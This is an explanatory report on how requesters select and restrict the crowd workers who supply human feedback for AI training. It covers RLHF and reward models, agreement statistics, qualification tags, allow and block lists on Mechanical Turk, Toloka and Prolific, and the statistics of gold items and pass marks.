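# Choosing and Restricting the Workers Who Supply Human Feedback for AI: Qualifications, Allow Lists, Block Lists and Separate Roles

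## What is human feedback data, and why restrict who supplies it?

Human feedback data consists of people's judgments of AI systems' output and examples people write for those systems to imitate. A typical item is a preference comparison, in which a person reads two answers a chatbot gave to the same question and marks the better one. AI developers train their models on many thousands of these judgments and collect more to evaluate finished models.

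A requester is the person or organisation that posts the work and pays for it. A worker is the person who does it, also called an annotator when the job is labelling or rating. The two usually deal with each other through a platform, a website or company that shows tasks to workers, returns their answers to the requester and handles the pay. A task is one unit of work, which can take a few seconds (does this photograph show a dog?) or, in some of the expert projects of 2026, several hours.

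Human feedback is hard for requesters to check, because a requester who already knew which of two answers was better would have little reason to ask. Where workers are paid per task, those who rush earn more than those who read carefully. Checking every judgment would mean paying for a second one, so requesters try to decide in advance whose judgments to accept.

### From one comparison to a trained model

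Suppose a worker sees two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and reads well but gets the physics wrong. The worker clicks A, and the platform stores the question, both answers and the choice.

So far the chatbot has not changed at all. The stored choice becomes one row in the training data of a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and produces a single number, a prediction of how well people will like that answer. Developers commonly fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

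chance that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the predictions unchanged. The reward model is therefore a proxy built from comparisons and does not measure quality on an absolute scale.

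Suppose the reward model already scores A one point higher than B, and a hurried worker clicks B by mistake. Training makes larger corrections when the data contradict the model, so the mistaken click pushes on the gap about 2.7 times as strongly as a correct click would. Enough correct clicks on similar pairs can outweigh it. But the formula doesn't take into account who clicked, so a physicist's choice counts the same as a random one unless the requester kept the random clicker out, gave that person's answers less weight or deleted them afterwards.

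In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No worker needs to look at these answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

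The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for a second dataset of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a compact way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four outputs yields six pairs. The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

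Forty people is a small group to have that much influence. If they had shared the ranking work evenly, each would have judged about 800 prompts, and the reward model then applied their preferences to every answer it scored. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

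The same sort of rating was the main test of the finished model. Contractors judged outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. A model trained to please certain people should do well when those people rate it, so Ouyang and colleagues also asked labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is fair evidence that the model had not merely picked up its trainers' quirks, but weaker evidence about the wider public's preferences, as Ouyang and colleagues concede. Bad ratings during evaluation mislead the developer about the model, rather than introducing errors into it as they do during training.

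RLHF is no longer the whole of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert describes it as one component, alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference labels can also come from AI models or automatic checks as well as from people. Human preferences are still used mainly where quality is hard to specify, which is also where a requester has the most trouble telling good judgments from bad ones. Although each comparison looks simple, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes collecting a large, high-quality set of preference data as expensive and time-consuming.

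### How far two workers agree

When no answer key exists, requesters often give the same items to several workers and look at inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often they give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters everyone. Two people who toss coins over pairs of answers will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

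kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. Take two workers who judge the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Worker 2 picks the first answer | Worker 2 picks the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 picks the first answer | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Worker 1 picks the second answer | 15 | 25 | 40 |
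| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two workers agree on 55 + 25 = 80 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Worker 1 picks the first answer 60% of the time and Worker 2 picks it 70% of the time. If their choices were independent, both would pick the first answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of cases and the second in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which means the workers achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

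The correction for chance agreement lowers the score more when one answer dominates. If two moderators each mark 95 of 100 posts as safe and agree on 92 of the 100, kappa is only about 0.16, because two people who say "safe" that often would agree on most posts by chance.

Even a high kappa shows only that the workers agree with each other. Two workers who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly, even when that answer is wrong.

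### Bad answers and honest disagreement

Workers can give bad feedback because they are careless, incompetent or dishonest. A careless worker could have judged a pair of answers but did not bother to read them. An incompetent worker read both attentively but lacked the knowledge to choose between them. Someone with no legal training, for instance, may well prefer the more fluent of two contract clauses even when it is less enforceable. A dishonest worker secretly gives the requester something other than what it is paying for, for example by claiming a degree they do not hold, letting a friend use their account, or pasting in an AI model's answer as their own.

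The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Careless errors tend to scatter, so a majority of other workers can often outvote them. But incompetent workers who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same plausible mistake, so a vote among them confirms it. Adding more such workers won't help, though testing for the relevant knowledge might. A dishonest worker may be able to pass that test, and has good reason to behave well wherever he suspects someone is checking.

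Two attentive, competent and truthful people can disagree about which of two replies to a medical question is better without either making an error, because one wants a direct answer and the other wants the warning first. Dropping one of them changes what the model will learn, which the requester may or may not want, but it doesn't make the data more accurate.

Disagreement among careful raters can look identical in the data to random answers. Whether careful raters split evenly over a pair of answers or every rater picks at random, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score, and kappa is low. To tell the two cases apart, the requester needs information about the raters, such as how they did on items with a known answer (gold items) or whether they make the same choice when shown the same pair again.

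### Where the controls sit

Requesters can check workers and their output before, during or after the work, and one contractor's experience includes all three. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who applied to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Before she could start, she sat an interview with an AI system that asked about her CV, signed a contract and agreed to a background check. Monitoring software was to run on her computer while she worked. Afterwards, her output went to other workers for review.

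This report covers the controls that decide who takes part. They include qualifications, which are tags on a worker's account that a task can require or forbid; allow lists and block lists, which name the people to admit or exclude; and role separation, which stops one person from, for example, writing an item and then checking it. The report also discusses controls on the answers themselves, such as majority votes or the deletion of suspect rows, where they affect who takes part. They often do, since a worker who fails a check may soon lose access to the tasks.

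### From Mechanical Turk to specialist firms

Much of what researchers know about such controls comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that no longer exists. According to IEEE Spectrum, it grew out of a system Amazon had used internally to divide work that was easy for people but hard to automate among many workers. Amazon opened it to outside businesses in 2005. AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, dates the public test version to the evening of 2 November in *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk*, a post about the first three weeks. Requesters posted "human intelligence tasks", or HITs, such as captioning an image or transcribing a recording, and workers anywhere did them for small sums. More than 500,000 workers once signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time and later organised other workers.

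Mechanical Turk's tasks came to include surveys, content moderation and AI training, and in 2018 Amazon tried to reposition the service as an annotation tool for machine learning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. News of the full closure came on 25 August, about five weeks before it took effect, and many workers heard it from each other. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Developers also lost access to its workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services they had used to send out labelling and review jobs. The only reason Amazon gave was that it had made "an assessment".

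Demand for human judgment did not end with Mechanical Turk. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* describes the closure as a sign that the business has changed, with AI now handling more of the basic tasks and specialised companies packaging the human work that remains valuable. This change also shifts screening away from requesters, who had to do most of it in an open marketplace. In a vetted pool, the platform checks workers' identity, and often their skill, before any requester's task reaches them. Specialist firms go further and recruit people by profession for a particular project.

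Mercor, founded in 2023, is among the largest of these firms; its rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In November the company announced a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. Yet The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, who share a little over $4 million, or about $130 each. This suggests that well under 1% of the network works on a given day, which leaves the firm many others to choose from.

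The tasks have changed along with the people. On Katya's first project, several hundred workers wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. On her second, she graded real users' conversations with a chatbot. Advertised rates vary widely with the credential. The post that first led her to Mercor offered copywriting from $45 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Applicants can gain so much by claiming a false credential at that rate that requesters have a strong reason to check.

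Developers have begun to screen the firms as well. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the boom in data companies from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes model developers who calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, training with and without a given batch and comparing the results. They blacklist suppliers whose data proves to be a mess.

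## How do platforms tag workers and build allow and block lists?

A platform's software compares its records on each worker with the conditions the requester set for a task to determine who may take it. Mechanical Turk's system ended when the marketplace closed, but much of the research on screening workers relied on it, and the remaining platforms work on the same principle.

### Tags and requirements on Mechanical Turk

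By default, any active worker on Mechanical Turk could take any task. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* explains how a requester restricted a task to certain workers. She first created a qualification type, a named attribute such as "Task Scores", and assigned it to individual workers, with a whole number attached if she wanted one. She then gave the task a requirement made up of the qualification type, a comparator and usually a value, for example "Task Scores, greater than or equal to, 80".

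A requester could arrive at the score in several ways. In Amazon's *Tutorial* on accuracy requirements, the requester posts a set of gold items, marks the responses and records each worker's result. She could also attach a test and an answer key to the qualification type, as Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* describes, and Mechanical Turk would then grant the qualification automatically. Or she could review workers' requests and grant them by hand.

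Two comparators ignored the score and tested only whether the worker had the tag. "Exists" admitted workers who had it, making the tag an allow list, while "DoesNotExist" turned them away, making it a block list. In Amazon's *Tutorial* on excluding workers, the requester builds a block list by creating a tag called "Excluded", assigning it to people who have done badly, and setting "DoesNotExist" as a condition for that tag on later tasks.

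A requester can use the same tag to admit workers or to exclude them. In Amazon's *Tutorial* on follow-up surveys, the requester uploads a spreadsheet that gives past respondents the tag "Completed My Survey Already". For the next survey, the requester can require that workers lack the tag, to recruit new people, or that they have it, to bring back past respondents.

The other comparators tested the tag's value against a single number or place, or against a set of up to 15 numbers or 30 places. Only workers who held the tag could meet a condition on its value, so someone who had never taken the test failed "at least 80" but also "less than 80" and "not equal to 42". A requester who wanted to turn away known poor performers and still admit newcomers therefore had to use "DoesNotExist" instead of a condition on the score.

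Workers had to meet every requirement on a task. Amazon warned requesters that if they set one requirement for the United States and another for Canada, nobody would be eligible. To accept workers from either country, requesters needed a single requirement with the comparator "In" and both countries listed. Two location requirements could sensibly be combined when one limited the task to the United States and the other excluded Florida and Georgia.

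Amazon also maintained its own qualifications, which covered the number of tasks a worker had completed successfully, the percentage approved, the worker's location (based on the mailing address they had supplied) and consent to see adult content. For an extra fee, requesters could restrict a task to "Masters", workers Amazon had selected for superior performance over thousands of tasks.

A requester could also choose how much of the task ineligible workers saw. By default, they could find and preview the task but not accept it, so they could judge whether the qualification was worth requesting. A stricter setting listed the task but blocked the preview. The strictest, which Amazon's exclusion tutorial uses, hid the task from them entirely. Each requirement could have its own setting, so a requester could hide a task from people on her block list while letting untested workers preview it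 and decide whether to take the test.

### What the approval rate measured

Amazon defined a worker's approval percentage in two ways. Requesters could approve or reject each assignment, which was one worker's attempt at one task. In its technical reference, Amazon counted all the assignments the worker had submitted, but in its guide to selecting workers, it counted only work done "for you", meaning the requester posting the task.

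The two definitions can give opposite results. A worker might have had 4,900 of her 5,000 assignments across the marketplace approved (98%), but only 150 of the 200 she did for one laboratory (75%). If that laboratory requires an approval rate of at least 95%, she qualifies under the first definition but not the second.

The marketplace-wide definition is more likely to be right. According to the technical reference, marketplace data determined the values of the system qualifications. Amazon also advised requesters to use high approval ratings to find people with a good history. If the rate covered only a requester's own tasks, a new requester would have seen 100% for everybody, and the advice would have been useless to her.

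On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate stood at 100% until the worker had submitted 100 assignments. Amazon's reason was that a single early rejection would otherwise lower the rate too much. One rejection in ten assignments, for example, would bring it down to 90%. As a result, a worker with 60 rejections in 99 assignments still showed a perfect record, and a requester who set only a minimum approval rate let in every beginner. To keep beginners out, Amazon told requesters to also require more than 100 approved tasks.

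Approved work hadn't necessarily been checked, either. If a requester took no action within 30 days, Amazon approved the assignment automatically. Some university laboratories approved everything for reasons of research ethics. A 98% approval rate therefore meant that requesters had rejected very little of a worker's work, and it takes experiments to tell whether the rate predicted careful work.

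### Working out who is eligible

Put together, an allow list, a minimum score and a block list define a set of people:

eligible = (allowed ∩ score at or above threshold) − blocked

The symbol ∩ means workers must belong to both groups, and the minus sign removes anyone on the block list. Suppose a requester wants workers to compare pairs of chatbot answers to tax questions. She has an allow list, a tax test with a pass mark of 80, and a block list of people who wrote some of the answers.

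| Worker | On the allow list | Test score | On the block list | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | yes | 92 | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | 80 | no | yes |
| Chloe | yes | 74 | no | no |
| Dmitri | yes | 88 | yes | no |
| Elif | yes | none | no | no |
| Farid | no | 95 | no | no |

Amara, Ben, Dmitri and Farid passed the test, and all but Farid are on the allow list. Dmitri is excluded because he wrote some of the answers, which leaves Amara and Ben. On Mechanical Turk, the requester would write this as three requirements: the tax score is at least 80, the project tag exists, and the exclusion tag does not exist.

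Small changes in the rules have large effects on a group this size. If the requester writes "more than 80" when she means "at least 80", she loses Ben. If she wants three people to judge each pair, the project stalls until she lowers the pass mark to admit Chloe, gets Elif to take the test, or adds Farid to the list, which excludes him even though he has the best score of the six.

She might also decide to admit anyone who is on the list or has passed the test, which would include everyone but Dmitri. Mechanical Turk had no way to combine different qualification types with "or", so she would have had to create another tag and give it to everyone who met either condition.

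### Automatic rules on Toloka

Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, went further than Mechanical Turk by letting requesters automate the decision to tag or exclude a worker. *Quality control rules*, part of Toloka's 2023 documentation, explains that each rule had an "if" part and a "then" part, and that if a rule had several conditions, all of them had to hold. To restrict a worker's access, the requester also set a scope and a duration.

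In one example from Toloka, a rule restricts a worker's access to a project for ten days after the worker skips ten sets of tasks in a row. The requester could instead set the restriction in hours or make it permanent, and could record a reason that the worker would not see. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* explains that some workers skip tasks to find the easiest ones, leaving the rest to others for the same pay.

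Other rules dealt with speed, rejected work and accuracy:

- A worker who submitted more than one of their last five sets in under 20 seconds lost access to the project for ten days, in an example from Toloka.
- Once a worker had completed ten assignments, another Toloka rule restricted anyone who had more than 40% of them rejected.
- For gold items, Toloka suggested calculating the share of correct answers among a worker's last ten, starting after the seventh, and shutting out anyone below 75%. Two mistakes in the first seven were enough.

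A rule could also assign a "skill", Toloka's name for a qualification, with a value from 0 to 100. For example, a requester could have the platform give the skill "Experienced" to anyone who completed more than 20 assignments. She could then open a harder set of tasks only to people who had that skill, as Toloka's *Assigning the skill* describes, which is the same test as Mechanical Turk's "Exists". Workers who finished a training exercise received a skill whose value was their percentage of correct answers, and requesters could also assign skills by hand.

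Toloka had three ready-made sets of rules for requesters who didn't want to write their own. The lightest limited daily earnings and restricted people who skipped too many tasks, and Toloka recommended it for getting many workers through a job quickly. The middle set added checks against gold items and the majority answer. The strictest also limited how much each person could submit and how fast.

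On Toloka, the requester now describes the data she wants, and an AI agent proposes the whole project, including the type of worker and the quality rules, for her to approve or change. She can still set audience filters for each stage of the work, but she chooses mainly among broad classes of worker. Toloka's *Expert human data is now available to all* lists these as general annotators, AI tutors trained in model evaluation, and domain experts in subjects such as law and medicine.

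Toloka has also moved its main automatic check from the worker to the answer. A language model reviews every submission against the approved rules, and answers that fall short go back for revision. Toloka reports that this system is 89.1% accurate at catching failures. Requesters deal less with individual workers than before. Under terms published in December, Toloka (2025) bars them from contacting a worker directly to ask for rework.

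### Groups and lists on Prolific

Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, still lets requesters control named lists directly. With a custom allowlist, only people whose IDs the requester enters can take part. Prolific's *How can I invite specific participants to my study?* warns against adding other filters, because each one can make people on the list ineligible. The ∩ in the formula means that a person must be on the list and also pass every filter. The requester can add people to the list after publishing the study but cannot remove anyone.

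A participant group is a reusable list that a requester can edit at any time. Prolific's *How to create and manage participant groups* describes these groups as static, meaning that they do not automatically add new people who match a description. Changes take effect immediately, even for a study that is already running, so people added to the group can see the study and people removed no longer can. Someone removed after starting the study can still finish it, and the requester must then approve and pay for the work. Each group also has a log where colleagues can see who changed it, how and when.

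On Prolific, requesters can exclude people by entering their IDs in a custom blocklist or by naming earlier studies whose participants should stay out. The second option covers everyone who took part, including people who gave up, ran out of time or had their work rejected, according to Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?* It misses anyone who finishes the earlier study after the new one has gone live. CloudResearch, a company that sells tools for online research, built a toolkit for Mechanical Turk whose ordinary exclusion covered only people whose work the requester had approved. A separate option called "Super Exclude" covered anyone who had accepted the earlier task, according to CloudResearch's *Excluding Workers*.

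Prolific can also build a block list while a study runs. The requester writes screening questions or an attention check and sets up a special completion code for people who fail. According to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*, that code can add the person to a participant group, and a filter on the study keeps group members from entering again. This works much like one of Toloka's if–then rules, except that the requester's own survey applies the condition. People screened out by the questions receive a small fixed payment of at least £0.10.

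All these lists identify workers by pseudonymous IDs, so they depend on each ID matching one person. A blocked worker can avoid the block by opening a second account. Prolific uses an outside identity-verification service to check that each participant is a real and unique person, and runs more than 110 further checks on response quality and possible use of AI.

### Four ways to exclude a worker

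Suppose Ben passes the tax test, joins the project and then starts answering every comparison in four seconds. The requester could respond in several ways, with very different consequences for Ben: block his account, give him an exclusion tag, restrict him temporarily, or let him keep working but discount his answers.

The bluntest of these on Mechanical Turk was the account-level block, which needed no tag or requirement. A blocked worker could accept no more assignments from that requester, although Amazon's *Block a Worker* notes that they could still submit those they had already accepted. A requester could block up to 100,000 workers, according to Amazon's *CreateWorkerBlock*. The two pages differ on whether the worker was told the reason. *Block a Worker*, which covers blocks made on the website, says the worker received a message with the reason, while *CreateWorkerBlock*, which covers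 blocks made through software, says the worker did not see it. The two methods may have worked differently.

Frequent blocks could also lead to a worker's suspension from MTurk. According to Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* (2020), the company investigated workers with frequent blocks or rejections and suspended those it found were not using human intelligence to do the tasks. It also investigated requesters who seemed to block workers and reject work unusually often.

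CloudResearch advised its customers to use tags for this reason. Moss and Litman, in *The Universal Exclude List*, warned that blocks from several requesters could permanently disable a worker's account, and they thought it ethically doubtful to put someone's income at risk this way. Robinson, in *How to Create a Universal Exclude Worker List*, called the block "somewhat draconian and extreme". As a new requester in 2012, he had blocked workers who gave inconsistent and poor answers. They complained in discussion groups, his rating fell on Turkopticon, a site where workers reviewed requesters, and he lifted the blocks.

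CloudResearch was promoting its own tool, though a free one, and it described the danger more starkly than Amazon, which said that an investigation came before any suspension. But Amazon's tutorial on follow-up surveys also urged requesters not to block workers for convenience, since this could harm the workers' reputations on the platform. A requester who blocked all her past respondents just to get new ones could have harmed the reputations of people who had done nothing wrong.

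An exclusion tag kept a worker out of one requester's tasks without affecting their access to other requesters' tasks, but the requester had to remember to add the requirement each time. CloudResearch's Universal Exclude List automated this step. The requester entered the worker's ID once, with an optional reason, and the toolkit applied the exclusion to every new study unless the requester unticked a box. If a worker was on both an include list and an exclude list, the exclusion applied. Workers could see the names of the qualifications they held, so someone with a tag called "Excluded" could easily work out what it meant.

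The toolkit stopped running studies on the day Mechanical Turk closed. CloudResearch's own platform, Connect, has a successor to the toolkit's block lists called the Universal Block List, which CloudResearch applies by default to a requester's current and future projects. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) points out that no platform can carry over Mechanical Turk identities, so the old lists are of little use there, and even requesters who spent ten years learning which workers to avoid have to start again.

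A temporary restriction makes more sense if Ben was tired or had misread the instructions. In its 2023 documentation, Toloka recommended temporary bans so that requesters would not run short of workers. Toloka said its own anti-fraud system banned a worker from a project for three days the first time and for longer after that. Suspicious activity on several projects led to a ban from the whole platform, which the worker could get lifted by sending a selfie with identity documents. Unless the requester had set up notifications, a restricted worker could not tell a ban from a shortage of tasks, so he had no particular reason to change how he worked.

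None of these measures removes the answers Ben has already given. Toloka warned requesters that a banned worker's earlier submissions still counted unless the requester rejected them or paid more to have the tasks done again.

The remaining option is to let Ben keep working but limit the effect of his answers. If five people judge each pair and the majority decides, one careless worker can change the result only when the other four split evenly. The requester can also give his comparisons half weight in training or leave them out. Ben keeps his income, and if he is cheating, he isn't alerted that someone has noticed. But the requester keeps paying for answers she doesn't trust, and majority voting can't correct his answer if he was the only person to judge a pair.

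## How is a worker's reliability measured?

Before deciding what to do about Ben, the requester has to estimate how often his answers are right, and she has only a small sample of them. His score on a test or a set of gold items depends partly on luck, and with so few items, luck can account for much of the difference between a good score and a bad one.

### What a pass mark lets through

In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024), researchers tested workers on Mechanical Turk with ten sample explanations that already had expected labels. To join the main task, workers had to label at least 8 of the 10 correctly and meet other conditions.

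Suppose a worker has the same chance p of getting each item right, and success on one item doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting exactly k items right out of n is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items are the right ones. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets exactly 8 of 10 with probability 45 × 0.9^8 × 0.1^2, or about 0.19. Adding the chances of 9 and 10 right (0.39 and 0.35) gives a 93% chance of passing. The same sum for other workers, and for a test twice as long, gives:

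| Worker's true accuracy | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% (flips a coin on two-way comparisons) | 5.5% | 0.6% |

Both tests require a score of 80%, but the longer one admits less than a third as many of the workers who answer only 60% of questions correctly, and it rejects slightly fewer good workers.

The share of weak workers among those who pass the ten-item test also depends on who applies. If half the applicants are 90% accurate and half are only 60% accurate, about 15% of those who pass are from the weaker group. If four in five applicants are from the weaker group, that share rises to 42% with the same test.

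Retakes help guessers. A worker who answers by coin flip and gets three independent attempts at the ten-item test, with new questions each time, passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.055)^3, or about 15.5%. If the same ten questions are reused, a worker who remembers them can do much better.

Making a test longer won't help if it contains the wrong questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that a test built from gold items cover the different kinds of question in the task. Testing workers also doesn't make a vague question clear. In the study of explanations, workers who had passed the test reached an agreement score of only 0.31 on whether an explanation was novel.

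### Removing someone after a few mistakes

Once people are working, the requester has to reason backwards, from a worker's score to the kind of worker who probably produced it. Suppose that 10% of workers guess on two-way comparisons and the other 90% are right nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 workers, 100 are guessers and 900 are careful. If each answers five gold items, the expected results are:

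| Gold items right, out of 5 | Guessers | Careful workers | Chance that a worker with this score is a guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 531 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 295 | 5% |
| 3 | 31 | 66 | 32% |
| 2 | 31 | 7 | 81% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 99.7% |

A worker with two right answers has an 81% chance of being a guesser, so about one in five removals at that score is a mistake. If the requester removes everyone with two or fewer right answers, she removes 50 of the 100 guessers and about eight careful workers.

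The 81% depends heavily on the assumption that one worker in ten guesses. In a vetted pool where only one in a hundred does, a worker who gets 2 of 5 right has a 28% chance of being a guesser, so most of the people removed for that score would be careful workers who had a bad run. Using more gold items helps a lot. In the original pool, a worker who gets 4 of 10 right has the same 40% score as one who gets 2 of 5, but has a more than 99% chance of being a guesser.

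Repeated checks give careful workers more chances to fail. A worker who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of falling below Toloka's 75% mark on a given set of ten gold items. Over ten separate sets, or 100 gold items, the chance of failing at least one set is about 52%, and it is higher if the software checks after every item. The ban in Toloka's example lasts ten days, which limits the harm of wrongly banning a careful worker.

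The same rule could also be slow to catch a guesser. Toloka advised requesters to make at least 1% of all tasks gold items. At that minimum, a worker would do about 700 tasks before the seventh gold item triggered the first calculation.

Some workers fail early because they have misunderstood the task. For *VQA Therapy* (2023), where workers marked the parts of an image that supported an answer, researchers reviewed ten random tasks from each of 20 workers and gave feedback where needed. Twelve workers passed the first review without problems, 18 passed the second, and all 20 passed the third. Removing everyone who fell short in the first review would have excluded eight people who could learn the task within three days.

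### Gold items and attention checks

An attention check can be as simple as a line in the task telling the worker to select the first option. It catches people who don't read at all, but a worker can pass it by skimming for odd instructions without comparing the answers. A gold item, which is a task with a known correct answer, is harder to spot if it looks like an ordinary task.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared disguised gold items with explicit instructions as checks on 90 Prolific annotators. For each type of check, they split the annotators into those who had answered every check correctly and those who had missed at least one, then compared the groups' accuracy on the other items. The gap was wider with the gold items, so these distinguished good annotators from bad ones better.

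For preference comparisons, the requester needs gold items where nearly everyone would choose the same answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues selected the pairs about which an existing reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest that human experts then check the selection, which seems wise. If the reward model scores long answers higher, for example, a worker could do well on these gold items by always picking the longer answer. Even a clean set of obvious pairs mainly shows whether workers are paying attention, and gives little evidence of how well they judge close cases.

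Gold answers can also be wrong. *SemStyle* (2018), which describes a system for writing image captions, used the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower and required workers to get at least 70% of gold items right. It revised or dropped the few gold items that workers kept missing, and added new ones from questions on which all three annotators had agreed. Adding items this way takes little effort, but if all three annotators made the same mistake, a later worker who answers correctly is marked wrong.

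Researchers can sometimes make gold items by damaging ordinary ones. In *QAScore* (2022), workers rated questions that computer systems had written about a passage. Each task contained 11 ordinary questions and 9 variants for quality control, some exact repeats and others deliberately bad. An attentive rater should score a repeat about the same as the original and a bad version lower. No one has to decide the right score in advance, but almost half of the ratings are used to check the rater.

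Gold items lose their value once workers recognise them. If each ordinary item goes to three people and each gold item goes to 300, workers who compare their items will find that the ones they have in common are mostly gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers encounter and flag repeated items when the pool is small. A dishonest worker can then answer the gold items correctly, guess the rest, and still score better than most careful workers. CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same gold item twice, so workers had to stop when the gold items ran out, and they could still tell each other the answers.

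Even without a leak, a fixed pass mark encourages workers to do just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues model a worker who weighs the effort of careful work against a bonus for passing. As the number of gold items grows, a worker comfortably above the mark becomes almost certain to pass, and so can save effort by moving closer to it. More gold items therefore improve the estimate of a worker's effort but don't necessarily increase that effort. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes an alternative that raises a worker's pay with each correct gold answer and lowers it for each gold item skipped, so another correct answer always increases pay.

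### How many gold items are enough

Each gold item takes up an answer that the worker could have given to a question the requester needs answered. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between gold items and other questions when workers estimate numbers, such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker's estimates are off by a constant amount, plus some random error. The requester estimates that constant from the gold items and subtracts it from the worker's other answers.

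If each worker answers ℓ items and k of them are gold, the average squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

As the number of gold items per worker, k, grows, the numerator of the fraction shrinks because the requester learns more about each worker. The denominator also shrinks because fewer answers are left for the real questions. The best k is roughly the square root of ℓ, the total number of items each worker answers. When ℓ is 100, the exact optimum is 9, and using either 1 or 50 gold items makes the error about two-thirds larger. If workers also differ in how much their estimates scatter, the optimum rises to about 15.

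The requester needs fewer gold questions if she estimates the workers' errors and the unknown answers together, because a worker's ordinary answers also give information about that worker. The best number per worker is then about ℓ, the number of items each worker answers, divided by the square root of the total number of real questions. With 100 items per worker and 10,000 real questions, each worker needs about one gold question. But this reduction depends on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler deliberately left workers' constant errors out of the model, the joint method needed almost half of all items to be gold and did worse than the simpler method.

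The square-root rule minimises the error in combined numerical answers. It doesn't cover choices between two options, and a requester can't use it to decide when she has enough evidence to remove a worker. The table of guessers and careful workers is a better guide for that decision.

Dropping workers just because their scores are uncertain can also improve accuracy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each answered 10 control questions. A selection method that penalised uncertain estimates kept fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of the larger group the budget would have allowed.

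### Estimating reliability without an answer key

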